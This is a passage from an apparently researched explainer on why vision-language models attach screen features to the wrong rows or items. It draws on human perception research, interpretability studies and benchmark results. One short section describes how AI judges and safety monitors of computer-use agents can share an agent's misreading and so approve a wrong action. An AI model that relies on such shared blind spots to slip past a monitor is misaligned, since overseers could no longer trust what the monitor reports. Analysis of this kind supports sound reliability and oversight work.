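# Binding errors in vision-language models that read screenshots of interfaces and terminals

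## What a binding error is, and why screenshots invite them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use these models to read computer screens, either to operate software from screenshots or to check what other software has done. A screen holds many small items, each with several features, such as a name, position, colour and state. A binding error occurs when the model detects features that are on the screen but attaches them to the wrong item. The term comes from psychologists, who described the same failure in human vision decades ago.

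An invented example shows the problem. A terminal lists four services on a server and prints each status word in a colour.

| Service | Status | Colour of the status word |
|---|---|---|
| backup | running | green |
| mailer | failed | red |
| queue-3 | running | green |
| queue-8 | stopped | grey |

A user sends a model a screenshot of this listing and asks which service has failed. The model answers "backup". If the same model can copy out all eight words and name all the colours without a mistake, it has read the contents correctly but assigned "failed" to the row above the one containing that word.

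### Four kinds of error

Other failures can also make an answer about the same listing wrong. In a recognition error, the model misreads a single feature, such as reading the 3 in "queue-3" as an 8. In a localisation error, it points to a place that contains none of the items in question, for example by giving coordinates in the blank area under the listing when told to click on the failed service. In a reasoning error, it pairs every service with the right status but then reports that one service is down when two are. A model may also leave out a row, which is a missed detail and gives no evidence about binding.

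A wrong answer is often consistent with more than one kind of error. Suppose a screenshot lists queue-3 directly above queue-8, and the user asks which service has stopped. If the correct answer is "queue-8" and the model's answer is "queue-3", the model may have matched "stopped" to the row above, or it may have misread the 8 as a 3. Telling the two apart requires a further test, such as asking for the names alone, but most benchmarks record only the final answer.

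A recognition error can look like a binding error. *TableVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables in images, includes a simulated photograph in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read 11.8 as 15.8. The misreading reversed a comparison with the 15.2 in the neighbouring row, so the model took its final figure from the men's row instead of the women's and answered 16.3 instead of 22.9. Anyone who saw only the answer would probably call it a binding error, because the value came from the right column but the wrong row. The classification also depends on what counts as a feature. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that a feature at one level of description can be an object at another. If digits are the features, the misreading itself could be a binding error, because the false 5 also appears in the neighbouring 15.2, and the benchmark's commentary suggests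 that this number may have influenced the reading. If whole numbers and words are the features, it is a recognition error.

Reasoning errors are easiest to establish when tests show that the model can read the facts. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, gave models a grid of cards with costs, weights, colours and compatibility rules, and asked for a set of cards that met every limit. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read every card correctly when it saw one card at a time, yet only 19.75 percent of its choices from eight cards were valid. Misbinding across the grid could explain part of that gap, but the score rose only to 33.50 percent when the model received the same facts as text instead of an image. For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers kept only the 362 grids on which the model had answered every question about individual cards correctly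 while looking at the whole grid. It still made a valid choice on only 5.80 percent of them. The researchers caution that reading one card and choosing among eight are separate computations, so the model may handle a fact correctly in one but not in the other.

### From image to answer

In most vision-language models, software first cuts the image into patches, small squares that the model handles as single units. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example size. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also passes information between patches, so that each vector reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels.

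A connecting layer then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use, and often reduces their number. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, this layer compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 reduces the number further, averaging the 4,096 patches of an 896-by-896-pixel image down to 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each vector therefore covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, tall enough for three lines of terminal text set 18 pixels apart.

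The language model receives the image vectors in its context alongside the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how, in Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context just as word vectors do, and the model then writes its answer piece by piece. Some newer designs, such as the "native" models in *From Pixels to Words* (2025), instead combine encoding and language in a single module.

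The language model has to work out from vectors, each representing a square of the screen, that "mailer" and "failed" are on the same line, because no step in the usual sequence produces a list of rows with their cells.

### Agents, judges and monitors

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. At each step it receives the user's instruction, a record of its earlier steps and a current screenshot, then writes a short reason and an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. A separate program carries out the action and takes the next screenshot. If the instruction is to restart whatever has failed, an agent that binds "failed" to the backup service instead of the mailer will restart a healthy program and leave the mailer down, though it will see the screen again in the next step.

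A judge is a model that decides after a run whether the agent did its task. It works from the trajectory, which is the record of the run's screenshots, actions and stated reasons. Suppose the agent tried to restart the mailer and the restart failed. A judge that mistakes "running" in an adjacent row for the mailer's status will pass the run, and people might not check it again.

A monitor is a model that checks an agent's actions for harm or for departure from its instructions. A binding error is dangerous when the agent and monitor share it. Suppose an agent told to touch only the failed service restarts backup because it has matched the failed status to the wrong service. A monitor that makes the same error from the same screenshot will approve the restart. A monitor that makes a different binding error may instead flag a correct restart.

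### The binding problem in human vision

Anne Treisman, the psychologist who did the most to define the binding problem, recalled its origin in her autobiographical essay for the Society for Neuroscience, *Anne Treisman*. If one system in the brain registers red and green, and another independently registers an X and an O, how does a person know that the X is red?

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system joins features by their location. On their theory, it registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, but combines them into objects only where attention is focused. As attention moves from place to place, the visual system combines the features at each location into one object.

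The theory predicts that a person will spot a single distinctive feature about as fast on a crowded display as on a sparse one, but will take longer to find a combination of features with every item added. In the first experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, with brown Ts and green Xs as the distractors. When the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts, search times rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested a scan of about 60 milliseconds per item. They rose a little under half as fast when the target was present as when it was absent, roughly as expected if people check items one by one and stop when they find the target. When the target was any blue letter or an S, each extra item added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained the target.

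If attention joins features, people should combine features wrongly when they have too little time to attend to them. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in a 1982 study, reprinted as *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (2012). They used "illusory conjunction" to mean a wrong combination of features that are all present. For example, a viewer looks at a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase and sees a green rose in a red vase. In the experiment, they briefly flashed three coloured letters in a row between two black digits, and people had to report the digits first. By Treisman's account in the Society for Neuroscience essay, people gave a letter the colour of another letter on about a third of trials, and a quarter remained after subtracting a baseline for plain misperception. Treisman had tried the task herself beforehand and thought she saw the letters clearly,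 until Schmidt told her she had been swapping their colours.

The subtraction matters because a person who missed a colour and guesses will sometimes name another letter's colour by luck. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, work through the correction for a display that shows two letters in two of four possible colours. A guesser will name the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half the time. Guessing alone should produce half as many swapped colours as absent ones, and only swaps beyond that number count as illusory conjunctions.

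The same reasoning applies to the service listing. A model that calls the mailer "stopped" has used a word from another row, while "paused" appears nowhere on the screen. The comparison must also account for some status words being more likely than others. Most services on most servers are running, so a model that cannot make out a status will tend to guess "running", which will match some other row.

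Psychologists still dispute why illusory conjunctions happen. A later reply, *Illusory conjunctions*, objects that when Treisman and Schmidt compared loaded and unloaded attention, they also changed how long people saw the display, how sure they were of the target's place and how soon they reported it. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues that the experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was neither too easy nor impossible, and that people make the most obvious mistakes at that level of difficulty. Henderson and McClelland attribute most swaps between close neighbours to crowding, the interference between items that are too near each other in the visual field. These swaps occur even when people can look for 15 seconds with no second task. Swaps between distant items typically need a very brief display and a competing task. Close spacing and a lack of item-by-item attention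 are therefore both possible causes in people, but only experiments on models can show which matters in models.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) ran the search task on GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four models found a green circle among red circles every time, with as many as 50 distractors. Their accuracy in finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects rose in both tasks, so number alone cannot explain the decline. These models are old, and their scores may not reflect current systems. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found more recent support for the pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model whose internal attention went mainly to distractors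 that shared a feature with the target.

### Why screens are hard

Interfaces repeat the same elements by design. Rows in a listing use the same few status words in the same few colours, and a settings page may show twenty identical switches. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk from this repetition by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. Models made the most errors when describing scenes with the most triplets. In a service listing, adding a second column is enough to create a triplet. If the mailer is "failed, enabled", backup is "running, enabled" and queue-3 is "running, disabled", the first two rows share "enabled" and the last two share "running", and a model can report a "failed, disabled" service that does not exist.

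Position also carries much of the meaning. Huang and colleagues note that location often distinguishes objects with otherwise identical features. On a screen it also links an item's features, since "failed" belongs to the mailer only because the two words share a line. But words that belong together can be farther apart than words that don't. In a terminal with characters 9 pixels wide and lines 18 pixels apart, a status word that starts 40 characters to the right of its service name is 360 pixels from that name but only 18 pixels from the next service's status. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model had to describe one cell of a puzzle grid and answered "a triangle with an X inside", a mixture of that cell and its neighbour.

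Work on tables confirms that alignment causes trouble, but studies differ on whether rows or columns are harder. *ViTaB-A* (2026) tests whether models can cite the cells that support an answer. Across models, row accuracy was about 1.3 to 2 times column accuracy, both for images and for tables in Markdown, a plain-text format. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found rows harder. Gemma-3-27B scored 70 to 74 percent on retrieving columns and 9 to 11 percent on retrieving rows. The results may differ because citing the source of an answer and retrieving a row on request are different tasks. A model that finds the right row but the wrong column gives the mailer's colour when the user wanted its status, while one that picks the wrong row gives another service's status, as in the invented example. Neither set of scores is a rate of binding errors, since misreading a cell or miscounting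 rows can also lower them.

Small text also causes recognition errors. A status word may be a dozen pixels high, and the names of neighboring items can differ by a single character.

### Where screens may be easier than photographs

Screens also have advantages over the scenes in these experiments. Text on a screen is sharp and upright, and objects seldom cover one another except where windows overlap. Most items carry a printed name, so a model can write "mailer: failed" and go on to the next row, which it cannot do with thirty unnamed green letters. Regular spacing may help too. Treisman (1982) proposed in *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects* that people can direct attention to whole groups when the display already groups the items. Rows, panels and borders group items this way on a screen.

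The layout in an image of a table sometimes helps a model more than the table's text does, because values can lose their connection to their rows when software converts the table into one long string. *MERIT* (2026) presents cases in which a model given only the string matched dates to the wrong rows or confused values within a row, and the image of the table supplied the missing structure. These cases were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

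Ahsan and colleagues offer a broader comparison, with 700 questions about tables that each model received both as text and as a rendered image. Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the strongest model in the test, answered about 65 percent correctly either way, so having to recover rows and columns from pixels barely affected its accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored about three points lower on images in two of the three formats and about two points lower in the other, while Gemma-3-27B scored six to eight points lower. However, each image showed a single table in a standard font with standard spacing, whereas a working desktop shows several such tables side by side among menus, icons and overlapping windows.

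## How a model keeps features attached to the right object

In 2024 Campbell and colleagues proposed that several odd weaknesses of vision-language models had one cause: objects that share features interfere with one another inside the model. Their search results fitted this account, because extra objects lowered accuracy only when some distractors shared the target's colour and the others shared its shape. The feature triplets were a more direct test. The same four models listed every object in pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones, and the researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes each picture used. Errors rose with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. However, the error score was the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, so the rise could reflect omitted objects as well as misbinding.

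In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lowest when all were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. The researchers attribute this to the same interference. But identical objects have no features to swap, so a model that miscounts them has more likely missed a detail, by skipping an object or merging two neighbours.

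In a puzzle made of three pairs of objects, GPT-4v scored 85 percent at naming all the features when the pairs shared one image and 100 percent when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100 percent either way, so even in 2024 not every model had this weakness on small displays.

### Why shared features interfere

Campbell and colleagues attribute the interference to how a model encodes combinations. A conjunctive code has a separate representation for every combination, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. A compositional code has one representation for red and one for square, and combines them as needed. For 20 service names and 4 status words, a conjunctive code needs 80 representations and a compositional code needs 24. The compositional code also generalises, because what a model has learned about "failed" applies to services it hasn't seen before.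 Its drawback is that it uses the same four representations for "mailer failed, backup running" and "mailer running, backup failed".

The researchers could not look inside the proprietary models they tested, so they inferred the code from the errors. They reasoned that a conjunctive code would not produce such confusions, so the models must use a compositional one. Haputhanthri and colleagues later tested this inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B by showing it one coloured shape at a time and comparing its internal vectors. Objects that shared only a colour or only a shape had vectors of intermediate similarity, as expected from a compositional code. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. This test used single objects, so it could not show interference. The team's evidence for interference is a separate finding that the model's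 attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

### Measuring binding in bits

A compositional code causes errors only if the model keeps no other record of which features belong together. Huang and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of that record a model keeps.

They describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code, F, records for each feature whether it appears anywhere in the scene. The object code, O, records the same for each possible object, where an object is a distinct combination of features. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. Z stands for the model's representation of the scene, meaning its internal vectors. The binding information in Z is

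I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before anyone consults Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Part of this total comes simply from knowing which features are present. The conditional form removes that part:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same feature code, F, as one with a blue square and a red circle, because both contain red, blue, square and circle. If the two scenes are equally likely, telling them apart takes 1 bit of information beyond F. A representation that holds only the features has a conditional binding information of 0 bits, and one that always identifies the scene has 1 bit. This measure differs from accuracy. If a representation always leaves one scene 75 percent likely and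 the other 25 percent likely, guessing the likelier scene is right 75 percent of the time, but the conditional binding information is only about 0.19 bits.

Binding has to supply much more information in a server listing. Suppose that 3 of 20 services have failed and the rest are running. There are (20 × 19 × 18) / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose the three, so a model could read every word and count the failures correctly and still produce any of 1,139 wrong listings. If all 1,140 are equally likely, picking the right one takes log₂ 1,140, or about 10.2 bits, beyond the names, the status words and the number of failures. The number of failures has to be given separately because F records only that "failed" appears somewhere, not how often. Without that number, any listing with at least one service in each state is possible, which makes 1,048,574 arrangements and about 20 bits. In practice, some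 combinations are more likely than others, since a database that stops often causes other services to fail, and that lowers both bit counts.

### What vision encoders retain

To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Huang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal vectors whether each possible object is in the picture. Their main test used DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder from Meta, on pictures of 18 randomly scattered coloured shapes. Each picture drew on six colours and six shapes, and the uncertainty about its objects was 39.9 bits.

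The probes take as input either the summary token, which is the encoder's single vector for the whole image, or the spatial tokens, which are its vectors for individual patches.

| What the probe read | Share of all binding information | Share beyond what the features reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, best probe | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

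The summary token holds less than half of the binding information, while the full set of spatial tokens holds nearly all of it. The amount recovered also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe adds up evidence from the separate entries of a vector, so it can detect red and square separately but can hardly detect a red square. A quadratic probe, which multiplies entries together, recovered 44.9 percent from the same summary token. Earlier studies that found little more than an unordered bag of features in encoders relied mainly on linear probes, so they may have understated how much binding information the encoders held.

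Most vision-language models pass the patch vectors to the language model, so the weak result for the summary token matters less for them. On these pictures, the encoder kept almost all the information needed to bind features to the right object. Huang and colleagues prove that later stages cannot add to that information, though they can lose it.

The tests used vision encoders and pictures of objects, not complete vision-language models and screenshots. The pictures were also easier than a terminal in one respect, because all the features of a coloured shape lie in the same few patches. The probe's attention almost always settled on the patch that held the object being probed. In a terminal, "mailer" and "failed" lie in different patches with blank space between them, so finding the right patch would give only half of the pair. The researchers also caution that a probe shows what someone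 could decode from the vectors, not what the model uses when it answers.

### Looking up an object by its place

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced how a complete model, Qwen2-VL-7B, finishes a caption that leaves out one of the objects in a picture. Their explanation involves attention heads, which move information between vectors. Each head computes a query at the current word, compares it with a key from every earlier vector, and copies content, called values, from the vectors whose keys match best.

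Suppose the picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the caption so far reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The model completes it in three steps:

1. At the words "red square", heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 match the words to the patches that show the red square and bring back its position.
2. At the final "a", heads in layers 18 to 21 read which positions the caption has already covered and compute the position of the object still to describe. Assouel and colleagues call this a position ID. It stands for a place, whatever is there.
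3. Heads in layers 21 to 27 find the patches whose keys carry that position ID and copy in their colour and shape, so that the model writes "blue".

The model links "blue" with "circle" because it fetched both from the same place, so no step needs a stored unit for "blue circle". This resembles Treisman and Gelade's proposal that people join features by location.

Two interventions support this account. In one, the researchers ran the model on a second picture with the objects' positions swapped, then copied the outputs of individual heads from that run into the original run. Copying the heads of the second step pushed the model towards the colour of the object it had already described, which is what we would expect if those heads carry a position rather than a colour.

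In the other intervention, the researchers deliberately caused binding errors. The picture showed four objects in a two-by-two grid, and the model had to give the colour of a named shape. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. This swapped the two objects' position IDs without changing the picture. When they made the swap in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour, with success scores of 93 to 99 percent depending on the pair. Swaps in earlier layers had far less effect.

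### How the lookup fails

Assouel and colleagues then compared pictures whose objects shared few features with pictures whose objects shared many. One version of a three-by-three grid used every combination of three colours and three shapes for its nine objects. In the other version, each object had its own colour and shape. The position IDs were weaker when objects shared features, both at the words that described earlier objects and at the point where the model chose the next one.

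To test whether weak position IDs caused the errors, the researchers replaced the layer 18 vector at the caption's last word with its average over the low-sharing pictures that had the same target position.

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, with replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Replacing the vector closed about half the gap. The new vector also gave the model the location of the right answer, so the result shows that many errors arise because the model fails to select the right location. Accuracy on this task does not distinguish a model that mixes one object's colour with another's shape from a model that correctly describes the wrong object.

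Assouel and colleagues leave open why shared features weaken the position IDs. One plausible reason is that, in the first step, the words "red square" partly match every red object and every square, so the heads may retrieve a blend of several positions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to similar distractors also suggests this. Shared features don't explain all the errors, however, since the model got about a fifth of the answers wrong on the larger grid even when the researchers chose the most distinct objects they could.

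### Where the positions come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) later looked for the source of the position IDs and found similar ones in other models. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, they studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families on pictures of three objects in a row or column. Their interventions showed that the vision encoder supplies most of the information about the objects' order, and that the language model adds its own version, which matters mainly when the encoder's is degraded. Strengthening the encoder's signal across whole photographs corrected up to 55 percent of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations.

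They also found that the signal spreads beyond the objects. Probes trained only on patches that showed objects could also read an order from the background, in strips that lined up with the objects. This may be the study's most useful detail for screens, because if the blank patches between a service name and its status carry the order of their line, the model has something that links the two words. But the probes had to distinguish only three positions, and a terminal may have forty lines.

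Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) report less favourable results for the encoder in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*. They trained probes to name the exact grid position of each patch in LLaVA and InternVL models. The probes succeeded in the encoder's early layers and largely failed by its last layers. Position became readable again inside the language model, by layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B and around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B. Signals for the four corners of the image carried over from the encoder to the language model, and seem to be enough for the language model to infer roughly where each row of patches ends. The two results are compatible, since telling the first of three objects from the third takes much less precision than naming one patch among hundreds, which is closer to what reading a dense listing requires.

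Position IDs may arise in other models too. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues from a simplified model with one attention head that position IDs arise in any vision-language model that encodes the positions of its patches.

### From shapes to letters and words

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the mechanism on text. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a capital letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model reached the answer in much the same way. At the word "star", a group of 16 heads matched the word to its panel and stored the panel's location. Other heads carried the location to the point where the answer begins, and a third group used it to read the letter from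 the image. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 16 matching heads with those from a run on a different strip, in 85.9 percent of cases the model gave the letter in the panel that the heads had located in the other run. Replacing the outputs of 16 randomly chosen heads had this effect in at most 0.1 percent of cases.

The same heads worked when the question named a colour, or when it asked for the letter next to a drawing of a cat. They also located the right panel when each panel held a three-letter word instead of a letter, but the heads that had read the letters were not enough to read the word. When only those heads could attend to the image as the model answered, it produced the expected word in 16.1 percent of cases and just the word's first letter in 79.9 percent. Finding a place and reading the text there are therefore partly separate processes, and either can fail alone.

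An early check in the same study separates recognition errors from binding errors. With all 26 letters in use, the model answered 98.0 percent of the questions correctly. Of the errors, 61 percent were recognition errors, in which the model gave a letter that appeared nowhere in the image, such as an O for a Q. In nearly all of these, the model's attention was on the correct panel. Letters from another panel made up 0.8 percent of all answers. A misread letter will sometimes match another panel by chance, as a guessed colour does in Treisman and Schmidt's experiment. If misreadings fell evenly across the alphabet, such matches would make up about 0.2 percent of all answers, so most of the letters from other panels were probably binding errors. Binding errors were rare, but each strip held only four large letters in separate frames.

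When a question has several answers, the model also has to track which ones it has already given. After it writes a letter, it matches that letter back to its panel and marks the list as done up to there. When the researchers cut the link between the latest comma and the letter before it, the model repeated that letter in 67.8 percent of cases. A model that transcribes a listing probably depends on a similar marker, and if it writes all the names first and then all the statuses, one skipped status would shift every later pair by a row. When the shape in question appeared in five of six panels, the model often listed the sixth as well. A similar error in a service listing would be to report every service as running when one is not. This result alone doesn't show whether the model misbound the shape or failed to stop listing panels.

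### What rows and buttons would require

None of these experiments used a screenshot of an interface, and a terminal listing differs from a strip of panels in ways that matter to the mechanism, most clearly in the distance between cue and answer. In the experiments, both were in the same object or panel, so a model that had located the cue had also located the answer. In a terminal, matching the word "mailer" locates only that word, while the status is in another column. The model would need a position ID for the whole line, or a further step that moves along the line to the status column.

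A benchmark of structured references in *ExBind* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this further step can fail separately. Models had to select table cells by description, such as the status of the project that belongs to Team B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the wrong cell in 57 of 120 cases, always in the right row but the wrong column. In one case it returned the cell with the owner instead of the status, as if it had found the cue and stopped there. The tables were given to the model as text, and *ExBind* makes no claim about the model's internal workings, so the result does not test position IDs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is also a small model. It scored 76.4 percent on the benchmark's broader set of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B scored 98.8 percent.

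Positions would also have to be fine enough to separate neighbouring lines. The objects in the study by Assouel and colleagues were 56 pixels wide and covered four patches of 28 pixels each. When terminal lines are only 18 pixels apart, one such patch can overlap two of them. A single vector can then contain parts of two services, and its position ID cannot distinguish which one a word belongs to. The names would have to be distinct enough as well. "Queue-3" and "queue-8" share most of their characters, much as a red square and a red circle share a colour, and this could make the match less reliable in the same way. Some instructions also involve two items. For "restart the service below mailer", the model has to track which service is the target and which is only the landmark. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports that models represent those roles separately from the locations.

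A button with its label printed inside it is most like the panels in the experiments, because cue and target are in the same place. A settings page with labels on the left and switches on the right is more like the terminal. The switches look the same apart from their state, so only position connects each one to its label. The key exchange that Assouel and colleagues used on coloured shapes would test this directly. If exchanging the position IDs of two lines also exchanged the states that the model reports for them, the model would be binding rows by the same mechanism.

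## How detail is lost between the pixels and the answer

A model can tell two terminal lines apart only if its vectors retain enough detail from each. Some detail is lost before the model runs, because the service hosting it shrinks any image above a size limit. The patch size stays fixed, so each patch then represents more text.

### Shrinking the screenshot

Anthropic limits the length of an image's longer side and the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches that its Claude models process. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches for models before Claude 4.7, and 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches for later models.

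Under the older limits, the service shrinks a 1920-by-1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819. A developer might expect 1568 by 882, but that image would need 56 × 32 = 1,792 patches, which is over the limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns about this mistake. At the smaller size, a terminal character that was 9 pixels wide and 18 high measures about 7 by 14. One patch covers about four characters across and slightly more than two lines down, so it always touches at least three lines.

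The width limit determines the scaling only when an image is at least twice as wide as it is high, as a shallow terminal window may be. A window 1920 pixels wide then shrinks to 1568 pixels, and its characters shrink to about 7 by 15 pixels. At that size, even a 16-pixel patch, the size Qwen3-VL uses, spans about two characters and includes parts of at least two lines.

The table applies current rules to a full 1920-by-1080 screenshot with 9-by-18-pixel characters. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, follow from OpenAI's published sizing rules for developers, who can choose the level of detail.

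| Model and setting | Size after shrinking | Patch width | Text that one patch covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 28 pixels | 4.1 characters × 2.1 lines |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 | 28 pixels | 3.1 characters × 1.6 lines |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" or "original" detail | 1920 × 1080 | 32 pixels | 3.6 characters × 1.8 lines |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 288 | 32 pixels | 13.3 characters × 6.7 lines |

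Google sets a budget of tokens, the units a model processes, for each image. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of 1,120 tokens for Gemini 3 and 4 models and recommends 2,240 for computer use. If the tokens divide the same screenshot evenly, each covers about 43 by 43 pixels at the default and 30 by 30 at the higher setting.

Even at full size, one patch covers parts of at least two lines. The lines can still be readable, since a vector can describe several characters. Shrinking is the greater danger on large screens. A 3840-by-2160 screenshot also shrinks to 1456 by 819 under the older Claude limits, which leaves a 9-by-18-pixel character about 3 pixels wide and 7 high. At that size a 3 and an 8 may look the same, so recognition errors become likely as well.

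OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy models lose when they receive images at low detail. The company, which sells access to many models, ran 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark of exam questions in image form. GPT-5.5 answered 79.0 percent correctly at the automatic setting and 65.2 percent at low detail, while Gemini-3.5-Flash lost only about two points. GPT-5.5 also wrote more reasoning at low detail, so each question cost slightly more despite the smaller image. These scores combine every kind of error, so they don't isolate binding errors, and exam questions only loosely resemble terminal screenshots.

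### Copying a grid of colours

Models also lose detail from images well within their size limits. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a 512-by-512-pixel picture of a square grid of solid-coloured cells. The prompt included a key, such as white for 0, red for 1 and blue for 2, and the model had to return only the grid as rows of numbers. The main tests used three colours, with 300 grids for each proprietary model and 10,000 for each open one.

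The table gives the two scores the researchers report. The first is exact match, the share of grids with every cell right. The second, in brackets, is cell accuracy, the share of individual cells that are right. Guessing would get about 33 percent of the cells right.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 97.3% (99.9%) | 100% (100%) | 99.0% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
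| 9 by 9 | 0% (65.6%) | 97.3% (100%) | 97.3% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 12 by 12 | 0% (41.5%) | 94.3% (100%) | 69.7% (99.2%) | 100% (100%) |
| 20 by 20 | 0% (33.7%) | 0% (64.4%) | 0% (87.8%) | 47.3% (84.3%) |
| 32 by 32 | 0% (0%) | 0% (34.1%) | 0% (38.5%) | 0% (35.0%) |

GPT-5-mini copied nearly every 6-by-6 grid perfectly but made errors on every 9-by-9 grid. The cells in the 9-by-9 grids were 57 pixels wide, about three times the height of a terminal line, so they were not too small to see.

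Part of the sudden drop comes from the scoring. A model that got each cell right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, would copy 44 percent of 9-by-9 grids perfectly but only 2 percent of 20-by-20 grids. But the scoring can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5-mini's cell accuracy also fell by a third between 6-by-6 and 9-by-9 grids.

The errors also came in clusters. Gemini-3-Flash copied 99.2 percent of cells correctly on 12-by-12 grids. If its errors were independent, about 31 percent of the grids would have been perfect, but 69.7 percent were. The other grids averaged about four wrong cells each. This could mean that the model occasionally lost track of its position in the grid, instead of misjudging single colours at a steady rate.

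The smaller open models failed on smaller grids. InternVL3.5-8B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, copied every 4-by-4 grid perfectly, 62 percent of 6-by-6 grids and no 9-by-9 grids. Qwen3-VL-8B got 71.2 percent of cells right at 6 by 6 and 40.0 percent at 9 by 9. Its published scores for 4-by-4 grids contradict each other. The researchers report a cell accuracy of 96.6 percent but no perfect copies. With at least one of the 16 cells wrong in every grid, the accuracy could be at most 93.75 percent.

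Neither score separates binding errors from recognition errors, such as mistaking a red cell for a blue one. If a model skips one cell and repeats another further along the row, it has made a binding error, because it read every colour correctly but put the colours in between in the wrong places.

### Losing the place

Error maps, which show accuracy at each grid position, give some indication of which error is more common. On 12-by-12 and 20-by-20 grids, GPT-5-mini stayed fairly accurate only in the top-left corner. In both 8B models, accuracy fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the numbers, and partly recovered in the last rows. GPT-5.2's errors at 20 by 20 formed horizontal stripes, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the jump from the end of one row to the start of the next. All three patterns suggest the models lose their place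 as they write. Gemini-3-Flash made most of its errors in the top and bottom rows, which that explanation doesn't predict.

In a separate set of runs on 6-by-6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B's cell accuracy rose from 69.6 percent with three colours to 82.2 percent with ten, even though more colours make a correct guess much less likely. This fits the interference between similar objects that Campbell and colleagues described. With more colours, fewer cells look alike, so a model can more easily return to the right one. The researchers offer a second explanation, that long runs of the same few digits make text generation unstable. A terminal listing in which nearly every service is "running" would create both problems.

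Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-VL-32B got 62.4 percent of cells right at 12 by 12, against 35.0 percent for the 8B version, which uses the same type of vision encoder. But in the InternVL3.5 family, the 38B model got 39.6 percent right at 12 by 12, against 46.2 percent for the 14B model, even though its encoder is about twenty times larger. In the developers' own tests, the 38B model also scored lower on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for locating items in interfaces, with 81.0 percent against 87.5 percent for the 14B model.

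### What the encoder still holds

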